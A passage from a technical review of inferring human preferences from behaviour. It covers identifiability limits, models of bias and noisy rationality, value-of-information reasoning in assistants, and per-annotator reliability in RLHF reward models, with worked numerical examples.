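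Near-optimal behaviour also reveals little about the strength of preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers people whose average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero as they learn. In general, their behaviour identifies only their preferred action in each state, not how they rank the rest. A model of noisy rationality reveals more because it specifies how often people make each mistake, but according to the paper, it assumes they know the value of every action perfectly.

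Assuming that people decide the same way in every task rules out the indifferent planner if their behaviour changes when only their goals change. It does not rule out reversal, because reversing both a person's preferences and their decision model in every task leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

Knowing what the person wants in some of the tasks is much more useful. Suppose the observer knows that Omar prefers tea to coffee and sees him choose tea. If he chooses drinks the same way he chooses lunches in advance, an ordinary Omar chooses tea with probability 0.9 and a mirrored one with probability 0.1. That choice raises the probability that he prefers the café from 0.50 to 0.73, and a second such choice raises it to 0.78. Reddy and colleagues used the same idea when they gave people tasks with known goals. The observer still has to learn the known preference from some other source,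 and to assume that people make important decisions in the same way as the minor ones used for the test.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from resource rationality, the idea that many apparent biases come from using limited computing power sensibly. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. An observer can build this idea into the prior over decision models, and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. They say that such a prior "may avoid" the problem. It counts against reversed preferences, since someone who thinks harder in order to do themselves more harm is not using their computing power sensibly, but not against the greedy planner, which needs hardly any thought. Armstrong and Mindermann say that redefining biases as sensible adaptations would be extremely difficult in practice, and would assume that people's goals are roughly the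 same as evolution's.

An observer could also look inside the decision-maker. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. The player may want the money and have estimated the odds from the cards. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and have judged from the opponent's confidence that the opponent's hand is better. The two utility functions are exact opposites here, but the observer could tell which is right from the player's decision procedure, provided that the observer knows what its parts represent. This is very hard to work out for a human brain, which has no labelled variables.

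*Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a program that could separate preferences from errors for some artificial agents. It searches an agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, then returns the first part as the utility function. The program can be much simpler than the preferences it finds. It would find nothing in a human brain, and a version that worked on people would need many assumptions about how they think.

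### What economists can identify

Economists usually assume that people maximise utility, apart from the momentary extra appeal of some options. This assumption rules out reversed preferences, but economists still cannot recover everything else from behaviour. Rawat and Rust calculate that with ten states and three actions, choice probabilities supply 20 independent numbers, while utilities, beliefs about transitions and the discount factor together contain 321 unknowns.

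We can always fit a person's choices by setting the utility of each action to the logarithm of the probability that they choose it. If Ruth orders soup 88 per cent of the time and noodles 12 per cent, soup gets −0.13 and noodles −2.12. Much like the greedy pair, these utilities reproduce her choices perfectly without assuming that she plans for the future. They generally aren't her real utilities, because they mix what she enjoys now with what she expects later.

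Economists narrow the possibilities by adding restrictions:

| To identify | Economists assume |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | They match the real probabilities, or the person's utilities are already known |
| The discount factor | A known value, or accurate beliefs and certain limits on utilities |
| Utilities | Known beliefs and discounting, plus either a formula with few unknowns or one action of known utility in each state |

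A study of serial fiction readers used the last of these. The researchers assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero and measured the value of reading on against that. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can fit behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong utilities, so it may mispredict what people would do under new conditions.

Without a restriction of this kind, more data from the same environment doesn't help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that shifts of utility that cancel out in that environment stay hidden. A second environment can reveal them. For example, at a discount factor of 0.95, the 95 for entering a room and the −100 for leaving it no longer cancel out if people have to stay for two steps. The loss then counts for only 90.25 on entry, so the room becomes more attractive by 4.75. Rawat and Rust cite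 a proof that two sufficiently different environments identify utilities up to a constant if the person is noisily rational in both.

Some predictions don't require full identification, because every utility function that fits the data gives the same answer. Rawat and Rust also describe economists fitting models to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicting how the treatment group would change its behaviour. This is good evidence that the restrictions work for prediction but, for the reason Christiano gave, weaker evidence that the inferred utilities reflect what people want. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on people who don't optimise, or on whether they settle for less because they can't do better or because they have irrational beliefs.

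### Choosing what to observe

An observer who has accepted some assumptions can learn much more by choosing which situations to observe. Dubey and colleagues studied how to choose puzzles that reveal a person's planning limits. In each puzzle, the person clicks on the branches of a tree to reveal hidden gains and losses, pays for each click, and then chooses a path. Simulated people planned one, two or three steps ahead and remembered only the last two or five values they had seen. The researchers scored each puzzle by the mutual information between these limits and the person's behaviour.

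When only the planning depth was unknown, the observer's success rate rose from 33 per cent with the uninformative two-level tree to 60 per cent with three levels and 72 per cent with six. When memory was also unknown, the observer identified both limits 17 per cent of the time with two levels and 88 per cent with five.

No tree was best for every purpose, since the smaller ones often gave more information per click. With the two-level tree, the observer was right about only one person in six overall. It always identified people with the shortest planning depth and the worst memory, but presumably only because it had learned nothing and gave everyone the same answer.

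These experiments show how to measure planning limits in simulated people whose utilities are known. Choosing better puzzles would not distinguish a person from their mirror image.

Interventions can have a similar role. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who learns from experience which option is best, while an observer sees only their choices. Suppose a diner remembers one bad meal in five as good. Two restaurants that serve good meals 75 and 50 per cent of the time will seem to the diner to serve them 80 and 60 per cent of the time. An unbiased diner whose restaurants really do serve good meals 80 and 60 per cent of the time makes the same choices with the same probabilities, so observing more choices never changes the odds between the two explanations. An observer who could check the meals might tell them apart. The confusion is fairly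 harmless in this example, because both diners are right about which restaurant is better.

Biechy and colleagues prove that an intervention can reveal confirmation bias, in which people overlook bad outcomes from options they already believe in. The observer arranges a long run of bad meals at a diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner eventually stops going there, while a biased one who was confident enough at the start keeps returning. The test doesn't work for every bias, because someone whose only bias is misremembering good meals as bad reacts to a run of bad ones just as an unbiased person would. It also requires giving people bad meals on purpose. Whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

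None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the policy in their argument already includes what the person would do in every puzzle and after every bad meal. Interventions reveal more of the policy, which helps an observer choose among a limited set of decision models.

Interventions can also change the behaviour that the observer is trying to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. The purchase is equally consistent with people wanting the product after seeing the advertisement and with the advertisement pushing them into acting against unchanged preferences.

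### People without a fixed utility function

All these methods assume that the person has a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this, giving the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country, where they are at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good.

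Behaviour can sometimes distinguish this from indifference. Suppose the person chooses each country half the time. If they were noisily rational with β = 2, the two countries would have equal utility, and making the second better by 1 unit should lead them to choose it 88 per cent of the time. If they still choose each country half the time, no utility function fits their choices with that β. An observer who considers only utility functions would have to lower β, and so would mistake a hard choice for carelessness.

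Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose, by weighing their reasons and values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. If someone had no settled view before the survey, the answer they give under either order is not an error, and the observer has no fixed preference to recover. Christiano likewise suspected cognitive science might eventually show that the question of what a person really wants is not well defined.

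One alternative is to give each option a range of utilities. When two ranges overlap, an assistant can leave the choice to the person instead of guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose modelling how people judge options by each of their values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then decide. They accept that utility functions can be useful approximations in narrow tasks where people are willing to make trade-offs, and ordering lunch is probably such a task. If Ruth learned that the soup contained no peanuts, she would order it and be glad someone had told her.

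## How rich should the set of models be?

Adding a decision model makes the family more likely to contain the true model or one close to it. But the observer then has to divide its belief among more possibilities, needs to see more behaviour to tell them apart, and often ends up less certain about what the person wants. Inference also takes more computation. Kim and colleagues report that their model with several planning depths took 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per round of training as the standard method. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that in the extreme case, where the family contains every decision model, the observer can learn nothing about preferences.

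### The automatic penalty on flexible models

Bayes' rule penalises flexible models without anyone having to add a penalty. If a model has an adjustable setting q, the observer scores it by averaging the likelihood over the possible values of q:

P(data | model) = Σ P(data | q, model) × P(q | model)

The probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets must add up to 1, so a model that can fit many patterns of behaviour assigns less probability to each.

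In the example of the café and the doughnut shop, a tempted Omar who prefers the café buys doughnuts beside the shop with probability 0.8. The observer would rarely know this probability. Suppose it thinks the probability could be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely. The table shows what the two versions of the tempted model predict for two meals beside the shop.

| Omar's two meals | Chance known to be 0.8 | Chance unknown |
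|---|---|---|
| Doughnuts both times | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Doughnuts, then café | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Café, then doughnuts | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Café both times | 0.04 | 0.33 |

Omar bought doughnuts both times. The flexible version gives this only about half as much probability as the other version does, because it also allowed for a man who resists both times. When the observer also counts the café meal he chose in advance, using the flexible version lowers the likelihood of the tempted, café-loving Omar from 0.576 to 0.297, and the probability that he prefers the café from 0.78 to 0.65. If he had resisted both times, the flexible version would have given that outcome eight times as much probability as the other version.

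An observer that picks the best-fitting setting instead of averaging over all of them would choose 0.9 and put the probability that he prefers the café at 0.82. With that method, making the model more flexible makes the observer more confident.

The size of the penalty depends on the prior over the settings. If the observer had learned from research on temptation that the chance was either 0.7 or 0.9, the probability for the café would be 0.79, and there would be no penalty. More data also makes the penalty less important. After the 20 meals described earlier, 15 of them beside the shop, the observer that knows the chance is 0.8 puts the odds that Omar prefers the café at about 57,000 to one. The observer that has to learn the chance puts them at about 14,000 to one, which is as good for most purposes.

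Allowing more kinds of behaviour in the models can permanently prevent an observer from learning someone's preferences. Suppose a tempted Omar's chance of buying doughnuts could take any of the five values in each place, whichever food he prefers. The probability that he prefers the café is then 0.41 after the three original meals and 0.50 after all 20, and further meals will not change it. This observer learns to predict his lunches very well, but it no longer assumes that Omar usually picks what he prefers when he chooses in advance. That assumption was the only link between a tempted Omar's behaviour and his preferences.

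The extra data that a rich family needs may also be hard to get. Steinhardt and Evans point out that learning about long-term plans requires long records of the same person, while most available data consists of short snapshots of many people. Companies that do follow individuals for years mostly see what they do online. For example, a company may record that a student read course notes every day, but not the exam the student was studying for.

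### Learning the decision model from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) made almost no assumptions about the chooser's biases. Their decision model was a neural network that takes a map and a utility function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate ten rounds of the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation, but it learns the numbers in that calculation from examples, so it can learn to plan badly. They could then infer utilities from an observed policy by holding the network fixed and adjusting the utilities until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

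The simulated people moved around random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried positive or negative utility. They used six kinds of planner: perfect, Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident that a move would have its most likely result, and underconfident that it would. Each planner had versions with and without noisy choices, making twelve in total. The observer received 8,000 demonstrations, each a person's complete policy for one grid.

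Shah and colleagues tried two ways of learning how these people planned. In the first, the observer knew the true utilities for 7,000 of the grids, trained the network on those, and then inferred the utilities for the other 1,000. In the second, the observer knew no utilities. It first trained the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and the utilities together to fit the people's behaviour. For comparison, they also tested networks that were trained on perfect or noisy planners and not adapted to the people. They also tested an exact planner that modelled people as planning perfectly.

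To score each method, they computed the optimal plan for the utilities it inferred, then measured that plan's true utility as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns from known utilities | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
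| Network, learns jointly from a rational start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, assumes perfect planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with a network loses more than learning the biases gains. They base this on the perfect planners, for whom the exact method obtained 98.1 per cent and the learned ones between 86 and 89 per cent. The claim also holds on average for the six people without noise, but not for all twelve people together. The exact planner obtained less than 10 per cent for two of the noisy people, and its average over all twelve was far below those of both learning methods. The experiment didn't include an exact planner with an adjustable amount of noise, which would have been a stronger competitor. The results therefore don't show whether learning the decision model is better than using a good simple one.

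The networks seem to have benefited largely from learning how noisy people were. For the six people without noise, learning from known utilities was no better than assuming perfect planning. An observer that knew only whether each person was noisy, and used the matching fixed network, would have averaged 85.7 per cent. But learning helped a great deal with the noisy Naive and Sophisticated people, reaching about 99 per cent, compared with 77 and 75 for the better fixed network.

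The grids may also have been too easy a test of bias. The exact planner wrongly assumed that the Naive and Sophisticated people were perfect, yet it obtained 96 to 97 per cent for those without noise. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an observer that assumes perfect planning can still identify the best square if the person eventually gets there, and can then go there directly. A biased route does little harm in a task like this, but bias would matter more if the person, like Omar, ended up in the wrong place.

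*Supervised Reward Inference* reports better results on the same grids with a network that has no decision model. The network learns to map a policy directly to a utility function from examples in which both are known. It scored close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person, and always did at least as well as the 2019 method with known utilities. The paper suggests that learning a planner and then running it in reverse may have limited the older method. If so, the loss that Shah and colleagues measured came from that technique and isn't a general consequence of flexibility.

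This approach needs many labelled examples. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled the wrong place, and the network had to infer where it should have gone. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, the network scored 0.93 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, and 0.50 after training on 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each. Labels are easy to produce in a simulation but harder to get for real people. The approach also requires people to keep behaving as they did in the training examples.

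### Good predictions from meaningless preferences

Shah and colleagues also tried joint learning without the rational start, learning both the network and the utilities from scratch. This obtained 2.6 per cent of the maximum utility for each of the twelve people, which suggests that the inferred utilities were unrelated to what any of them wanted.

Yet this version, joint learning from scratch, was the best at predicting actions. The researchers moved the walls, kept the utilities the same and asked each method to predict the perfect planner's actions. Joint learning from scratch was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 62 to 64 per cent for the learning methods that had recovered the utilities well. The exact planner got 98.1 per cent of the utility but predicted only 26 per cent of the actions correctly. Its low accuracy is partly an artefact, because several actions are often equally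 good on a grid, so a method with exactly the right utilities can still predict the wrong one.

This probably happens because, when the network and the utilities are both learned from scratch, nothing ties high utilities to the squares the person likes. The utilities can be any code that helps the network predict where the person will go. Training the network on perfect planners first prevents this, because the network learns to move towards high utilities before it sees any biased behaviour.

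Steinhardt and Evans had described a related danger two years earlier. In their example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would lower its accuracy below 99 per cent.

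Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, and the goal model gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 every day, including the last. The enjoyment model predicts day 100 badly, but the full 100 days still favor it by about 139 to one. The goal model would need to average about 0.95 a day to overtake it. An observer whose set includes both models would therefore conclude that the person likes being bored, and would expect the person to ignore a shortcut to the goal. Adding more models helps only if one of them corrects the small errors in the goal model, since otherwise the observer only gains more ways to predict the first 99 days.

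One could object that a model that includes the goal should predict the details better, because people who work towards a goal work differently from people who enjoy the work. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but they point out that the same expectation failed in language research. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence had been better at predicting the next word. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the utility function, such as the one for day 100, and making sure the model gets those right.

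### Noise in habits instead of actions

There are options between a short list of named biases and a network that can learn anything. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, keep the formula for noisy rationality but apply it to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total utility a person can expect from following it. In this model, a person settles on one policy, usually a fairly good one, and sticks to it. The family contains every possible policy, so it can represent any consistent habit without explaining where the habit came from. The formula acts as a prior that favours good habits.

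Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who has taken the same inferior route four days in a row. Noisy rationality treats each morning as a separate choice, so an observer that already knows the commuter's preferences still expects the best route on day five. Under their alternative, the observer learns the commuter's habit from past trips. In a small version with two routes, the slower one loses 1 unit of utility per trip, and the commuter's habit is to take it on either 10, 50 or 90 per cent of days. With β = 2 and J measured per trip, these habits have prior probabilities of 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, and the observer expects the slower route on day one with probability 0.31. After four days on the slower route, this rises to 0.83.

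Realistic problems have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes the current situation and a string of random numbers, and each string makes it follow a different policy. The training favours policies that obtain high utility but differ from one another. An observer can then infer which strings fit a person's behaviour.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality was no better than chance at predicting a player's next action. The new model was nearly as good as a network trained on many other people's games, and it needed less than three minutes of play to adapt to each player. They also used both models to train artificial partners for a simulated human player, and the partners trained with the new model did better. Giving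 the partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come from adapting to the individual.

The players in these tests had a known goal, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave the inference of preferences to future work. They expect better predictions to lead to better inferences, but Shah and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always happen. Laidlaw and Dragan's model can be applied to Omar, who ate doughnuts at 12 of his 20 meals. If his favourite is worth 1 unit more per meal, this policy loses him an average of 0.6 units per meal if he prefers the café and 0.4 if he prefers doughnuts. With β = 2 and J measured per meal, the odds that he prefers doughnuts are only about 1.5 to one. An observer that considers only noisy choosers puts them at 6,561 to one. The model avoids that confident mistake, but it doesn't discover that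 Omar prefers the café, because it doesn't distinguish his choices at the shop door from the others.

### Reliability that depends on the situation

An observer can treat some choices differently by letting β vary. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s), so that a person can be reliable in some states and erratic in others:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) × U(s))

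Suppose the observer thinks that Omar picks his favourite with probability 0.9 when he chooses in advance. Beside the shop, it thinks he is equally likely to be just as reliable or to choose at random. After the 20 meals, this observer puts the odds that he prefers the café at about 5,800 to one. Its model of his choices beside the shop is wrong, since random choice would give doughnuts half the time and Omar buys them four times in five. But it has correctly learned to ignore those choices, without needing a theory of temptation.

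The inference did depend on knowing where Omar is reliable. If he might also choose at random when he plans ahead, another good explanation of his meals is that he loves doughnuts and chooses carefully at the shop door but carelessly in advance. The probability that he prefers the café is then only 0.66.

β(s) and U(s) appear only as a product, just as a single β and the scale of the utilities do. Lerner accepts that we can't separate the two using one person's behaviour, and proposes studying several people who share a goal but are unreliable in different places. The method seemed to work on a small simulated grid, but Lerner did not manage to run the main experiments.

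Other researchers bring in the missing information from outside. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating even a single β requires a task in which the utilities are already known. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of a task. A person first demonstrates the task freely, and the robot then asks them to demonstrate it again while paying attention to features they had neglected. The robot assumes that the person's utility function is the same in both sets of demonstrations, but that β is high for the requested features in the second set because it asked the person to attend to them. In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), β depends on which two options a teacher is comparing, so a teacher can judge some comparisons expertly and others poorly.

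Many methods are much simpler than this. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods require the designer to choose one value of β in advance. The paper's own method does too. In its experiments, the choice of β explained more of the variation in results when there were more demonstrations.

A very small addition can also limit how much an occasional misclick misleads the observer. The 2023 survey describes a model in which people follow noisy rationality 90 per cent of the time and otherwise choose completely at random. In a choice between two options, each option then has a probability of at least 0.05, so a single choice can never change the odds by more than a factor of 19. The addition doesn't help much with a recurring mistake, because the factors from each choice still multiply.

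### Comparing 526 utility functions

The set of utility functions can also be too small or too large. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) compared 526 forms of utility function on the choices of 73 students, who also predicted one another's choices. In each round, a student chose between two ways of giving points to themselves and another player. The forms all used the same noisy-rational choice rule but differed in 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether people care about the other player's points, whether they mind being behind as much as being ahead, and whether twice the points are worth twice as much.

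If the utility function omits one of these motives, we may attribute that motive's effects to another. In many experiments, people divide a fixed sum, so someone who starts with more and gives some away also makes the split more equal. If the function has no term for generosity, we will infer that a generous person dislikes inequality. Stanley and colleagues drew all the payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which separates the two motives.

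They compared the forms with the Bayesian information criterion, which approximates the automatic penalty when there is a lot of data:

BIC = k × ln(n) + 2 × NLL

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of responses and NLL is minus the log-likelihood of the best fit. Lower scores are better.

| Parameters in the form | NLL of the best such form | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,274 | 6,557 |
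| 2 | 2,932 | 5,882 |
| 4 | 2,657 | 5,350 |
| 7 | 2,526 | 5,113 |
| 9 | 2,525 | 5,130 |

The best form overall has seven parameters. The nine-parameter form fits slightly better, but not by enough to offset the penalty for its extra parameters. In the seven-parameter form, most people care about a stranger's points but weight their own about nine times as heavily.

However, this comparison penalises extra parameters only lightly. Stanley and colleagues fitted separate values for each student, so the seven-parameter form used at least 511 numbers to describe the group, but they set k to only seven. A rough recalculation from their results, counting every student's parameters, favours forms with two or three parameters. In tests on simulated students, their procedure did identify the true form once each student had played more than 76 games. But the true form in those tests was mostly the seven-parameter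 one, so they don't show whether the procedure would choose seven parameters when the truth was simpler.

The students also differed in which form fitted them best. For 37 of the 73, a different form fitted better than the overall winner. It treats payoffs as gains or losses relative to the midpoint of 3, and can weight losses differently. Using the winning form for everyone achieved 95.4 per cent of the improvement over guessing that came from giving each student their own best form. Two forms achieved 98.1 per cent and three achieved 99.0. Stanley and colleagues tried several standard rules for deciding when to stop adding forms, and got answers of three, four, five or eight. They conclude that the right number depends on whether the aim is to describe the group compactly or to predict individuals accurately.

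BIC also can't show whether a student's extra weight on losses is part of what the student wants or a mistake in judging payoffs, because both interpretations predict the same choices.

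## How is the method used in assistants and language models?

An assistant that has watched Omar's lunches eventually has to book one, even if it is still unsure what he wants. The usual rule is to choose the action a with the highest expected utility, averaged over every pair of utility function and decision model in the posterior:

EU(a) = Σ P(U, m | actions) × V(a, U, m)

V(a, U, m) is the utility, according to U, of the outcome if the assistant does a and the person then behaves as decision model m predicts. If the assistant books the lunch, Omar has nothing left to decide, so the assistant needs only the probability that he prefers the café. If it only gives him directions, the decision model matters too. A Naive Omar will stop for doughnuts if he takes the main road, so the assistant should suggest the back road.

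### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the right lunch is worth 1 to Omar and the wrong one −1. The assistant can also ask him first. He will answer truthfully, but the interruption subtracts 0.3, so asking is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. What the assistant does after his three meals depends on which decision models it considers.

| Decision models considered | Probability that he prefers the café | Value of the best booking | Value of asking | Decision |
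|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy only | 0.10 | 0.80 (doughnuts) | 0.70 | Books doughnuts |
| Tempted only | 0.88 | 0.75 (café) | 0.70 | Books the café |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.57 (café) | 0.70 | Asks |

Only the assistant that considers both models asks Omar a question. The one that considers only noisy choosers books doughnuts for lunch, which has an expected value of −0.57 under the two-model posterior. Its wrong model makes it overconfident, so it picks the wrong lunch and also judges that a question would waste Omar's time.

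*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to assistants built on language models. The value of information is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer to a question, minus the value of the best action now. It is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43 for the assistant with both models, which is more than the penalty for asking, and 0.20 for the assistant with only the noisy model, which is less.

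A common alternative is to ask a question whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but this doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on a mixture of guessing games, in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best-tuned threshold scored 11.49. Across all tasks and penalties, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

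Sometimes it is better for an assistant to act first and let the person object. If having to exchange a wrong lunch reduces its value to Omar by 0.3, booking the café is worth 1 − 0.22 × 0.3 = 0.93, so the assistant shouldn't ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the calculation. When simulated users could easily correct a wrong answer, the paper's assistant calculated that asking first often had no benefit. On household tasks without this option, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

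Relying on corrections is risky if the person's mistakes are systematic. The assistant with only the noisy model would order doughnuts, and if Omar found them on his desk and was tempted, he would probably eat them. The assistant would then treat the lack of a correction as further evidence that he likes doughnuts.

Both groups get their probabilities by prompting a language model to suggest what the user might want and rate how well each suggestion fits the conversation. Their assistants therefore represent uncertainty about the user's preferences, but they have no explicit list of ways the user might be biased or misinformed.

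### Answers are also behaviour

The calculation changes if Omar's answers are sometimes wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with assistants that must distinguish a real change of preference from tampering with their memory, analyses this case. If Omar's answer is right nine times in ten, following it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.3 for the interruption. Booking the café immediately is worth 0.57, so the assistant no longer asks. His answers would have to be right more than 93 per cent of the time to justify asking.

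The analysis in *CAPTURE* requires wrong answers to be equally likely whichever option is right, but temptation breaks this assumption. Suppose the assistant asks Omar while he is beside the doughnut shop, and he answers the way he chooses there. The probability that he prefers the café falls only from 0.78 to 0.76 if he says "doughnuts", and rises to 0.88 if he says "café". The assistant books the café either way, so the question is worth nothing. The same question would be worth up to 0.23 in the morning, when he is right nine times in ten.

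An assistant that books the café after Omar has asked for doughnuts relies heavily on its theory of temptation. A milder option is to advise him and let him decide. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) studies an adviser that infers a person's preferences and biases together while making recommendations. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing a shop's stock, it did better than an adviser that ignored biases. Advising also worked better than first learning the person's preferences and then taking over the task.

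### Proposals that are hard to judge

People can reject good advice because checking it is too much work. A programmer may turn down a large rewrite that would improve the code, but accept a small patch that is easy to read. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this with a formula for the probability that a user accepts a proposed change:

P(accept) = σ(κ × [gain − ρ × g(d)])

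Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The gain is how much more the user values the proposed version than the current one. The distance d between the two versions measures the size of the change, g(d) is the resulting burden of checking it, and ρ is how much that burden puts off this user. The parameter κ has the same role as β. Without the burden, the formula is noisy rationality applied to two options.

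The researchers derive the formula by assuming that people have a default response and need mental effort to depart from it. They also assume that the default leans further towards rejection when the change is larger.

Suppose a change is worth 5 to a writer, with κ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and g(d) = d². The writer accepts the change 91 per cent of the time if it is three steps from the current draft, but only 8 per cent of the time if it is five steps away. An assistant that left out the burden would expect a rejection less than 1 per cent of the time at either distance, so it would treat a rejection of the larger change as strong evidence that the writer disliked the idea.

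A proposal that the user will probably reject can be the best way to learn how much checking puts them off. Zhu and colleagues measure what a response reveals about ρ by its Fisher information, which is higher when a small change in ρ would noticeably change the response:

information = κ² × g(d)² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of acceptance. Tiny and huge changes both reveal little, because tiny ones are easy to check whatever ρ is and everyone rejects huge ones. In one of their examples, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and the gain equals the distance. The user accepts a proposal at distance 2 half the time and one at distance 3 only 18 per cent of the time, but the proposal at distance 3 is about three times as informative. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the user is more likely to reject than accept a proposal at the most informative distance.

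Zhu and colleagues' assistant keeps an exact posterior over a grid of possible users. It looks two proposals ahead, computing the updated posterior and its next proposal for each possible response to the first. They tested it in two simulated tasks. In the corridor task, a shared path splits into four branches, only one of which leads to the user's goal, and the assistant has five proposals to get the user there. In the probe task, the assistant has two proposals. It can go straight for one of two goals, or first suggest a small step towards one to see how the user reacts.

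The percentages show how often each assistant got the user to the right goal when checking was costly.

| Assistant | Corridor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plans one proposal ahead | 21.5 | 55.0 |
| Plans two ahead, without anticipating what it will learn | 76.5 | 55.5 |
| Plans two ahead and anticipates what it will learn | 51.5 | 81.5 |
| Already knows the user's preferences and limits | 99.0 | 99.5 |

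In the probe task, users accept a direct proposal of the right goal 95 per cent of the time and of the wrong goal 88 per cent of the time, so their response reveals little about whether the goal is right. They accept a small step in the right direction 62 per cent of the time, but other small steps only 3 per cent of the time. The full planner always took the small step first, and the other two planners never did.

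The corridor results are harder to interpret. The full planner did much better than the one that planned a single proposal ahead, which mostly kept proposing distant goals that users rejected. But the full planner did 25 percentage points worse than a planner that looked equally far ahead and ignored what it would learn. Zhu and colleagues explain that users' responses in this task are informative anyway, so anticipating them is partly redundant. That would explain a tie better than such a large loss. The corridor task therefore supports planning ahead and modelling the burden of checking, but not planning around what the assistant will learn.

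When the penalty for checking was smaller, the full planner was no better than the simple ones, even in the corridor. The simulated users also followed the response model the assistant assumed, so the tests don't show what would happen if real users rejected proposals for other reasons.

### Training language models on human comparisons

Companies also infer preferences on a large scale when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that explains these choices, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring answers. The standard approach assumes that annotators are noisily rational about these scores, an assumption statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*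 (2026), a statistical review, points out that the usual version assumes all annotators share one set of preferences and one way of expressing them. If everyone has the same β, its value only sets the scale of the scores.

Giving each annotator a separate β can change which answer the reward model favours. Suppose one careful annotator with β = 2 picks answer A, and two careless ones with β = 0.5 pick answer B. If the two answers differ in reward by 1, the careful choice multiplies the odds that A is better by e² = 7.39, and the two careless choices together divide them by e = 2.72. Starting from even odds, this gives 2.72 to one in favour of A. If the reward model assumed β = 1 for all three annotators, the odds would be 2.72 to one in favour of B.

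The review describes methods that estimate β for each annotator, let it vary with the type of question or the annotator's background, or use it to choose whom to ask.

A β for each person still leaves out differences in what people want. If half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, a pooled model may show no preference about length, though every annotator has one. *PEBS* (2026) makes a similar criticism of pooling. It adjusts the reward model's scores separately for each annotator, but pulls the adjustments towards a common value so that a few odd ratings don't have too much influence. The review adds that researchers must decide whether they want to estimate an average utility, one for each group or one for each person, a choice they can't settle with better statistics.

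*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) replaces β with a confusion matrix for each annotator. This table gives the probability that the annotator reports each label (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied) for each possible true preference. It can therefore represent systematic errors, such as reporting a tie when one answer is better. The method alternates between estimating the tables and estimating the true preferences, using each to improve the other.

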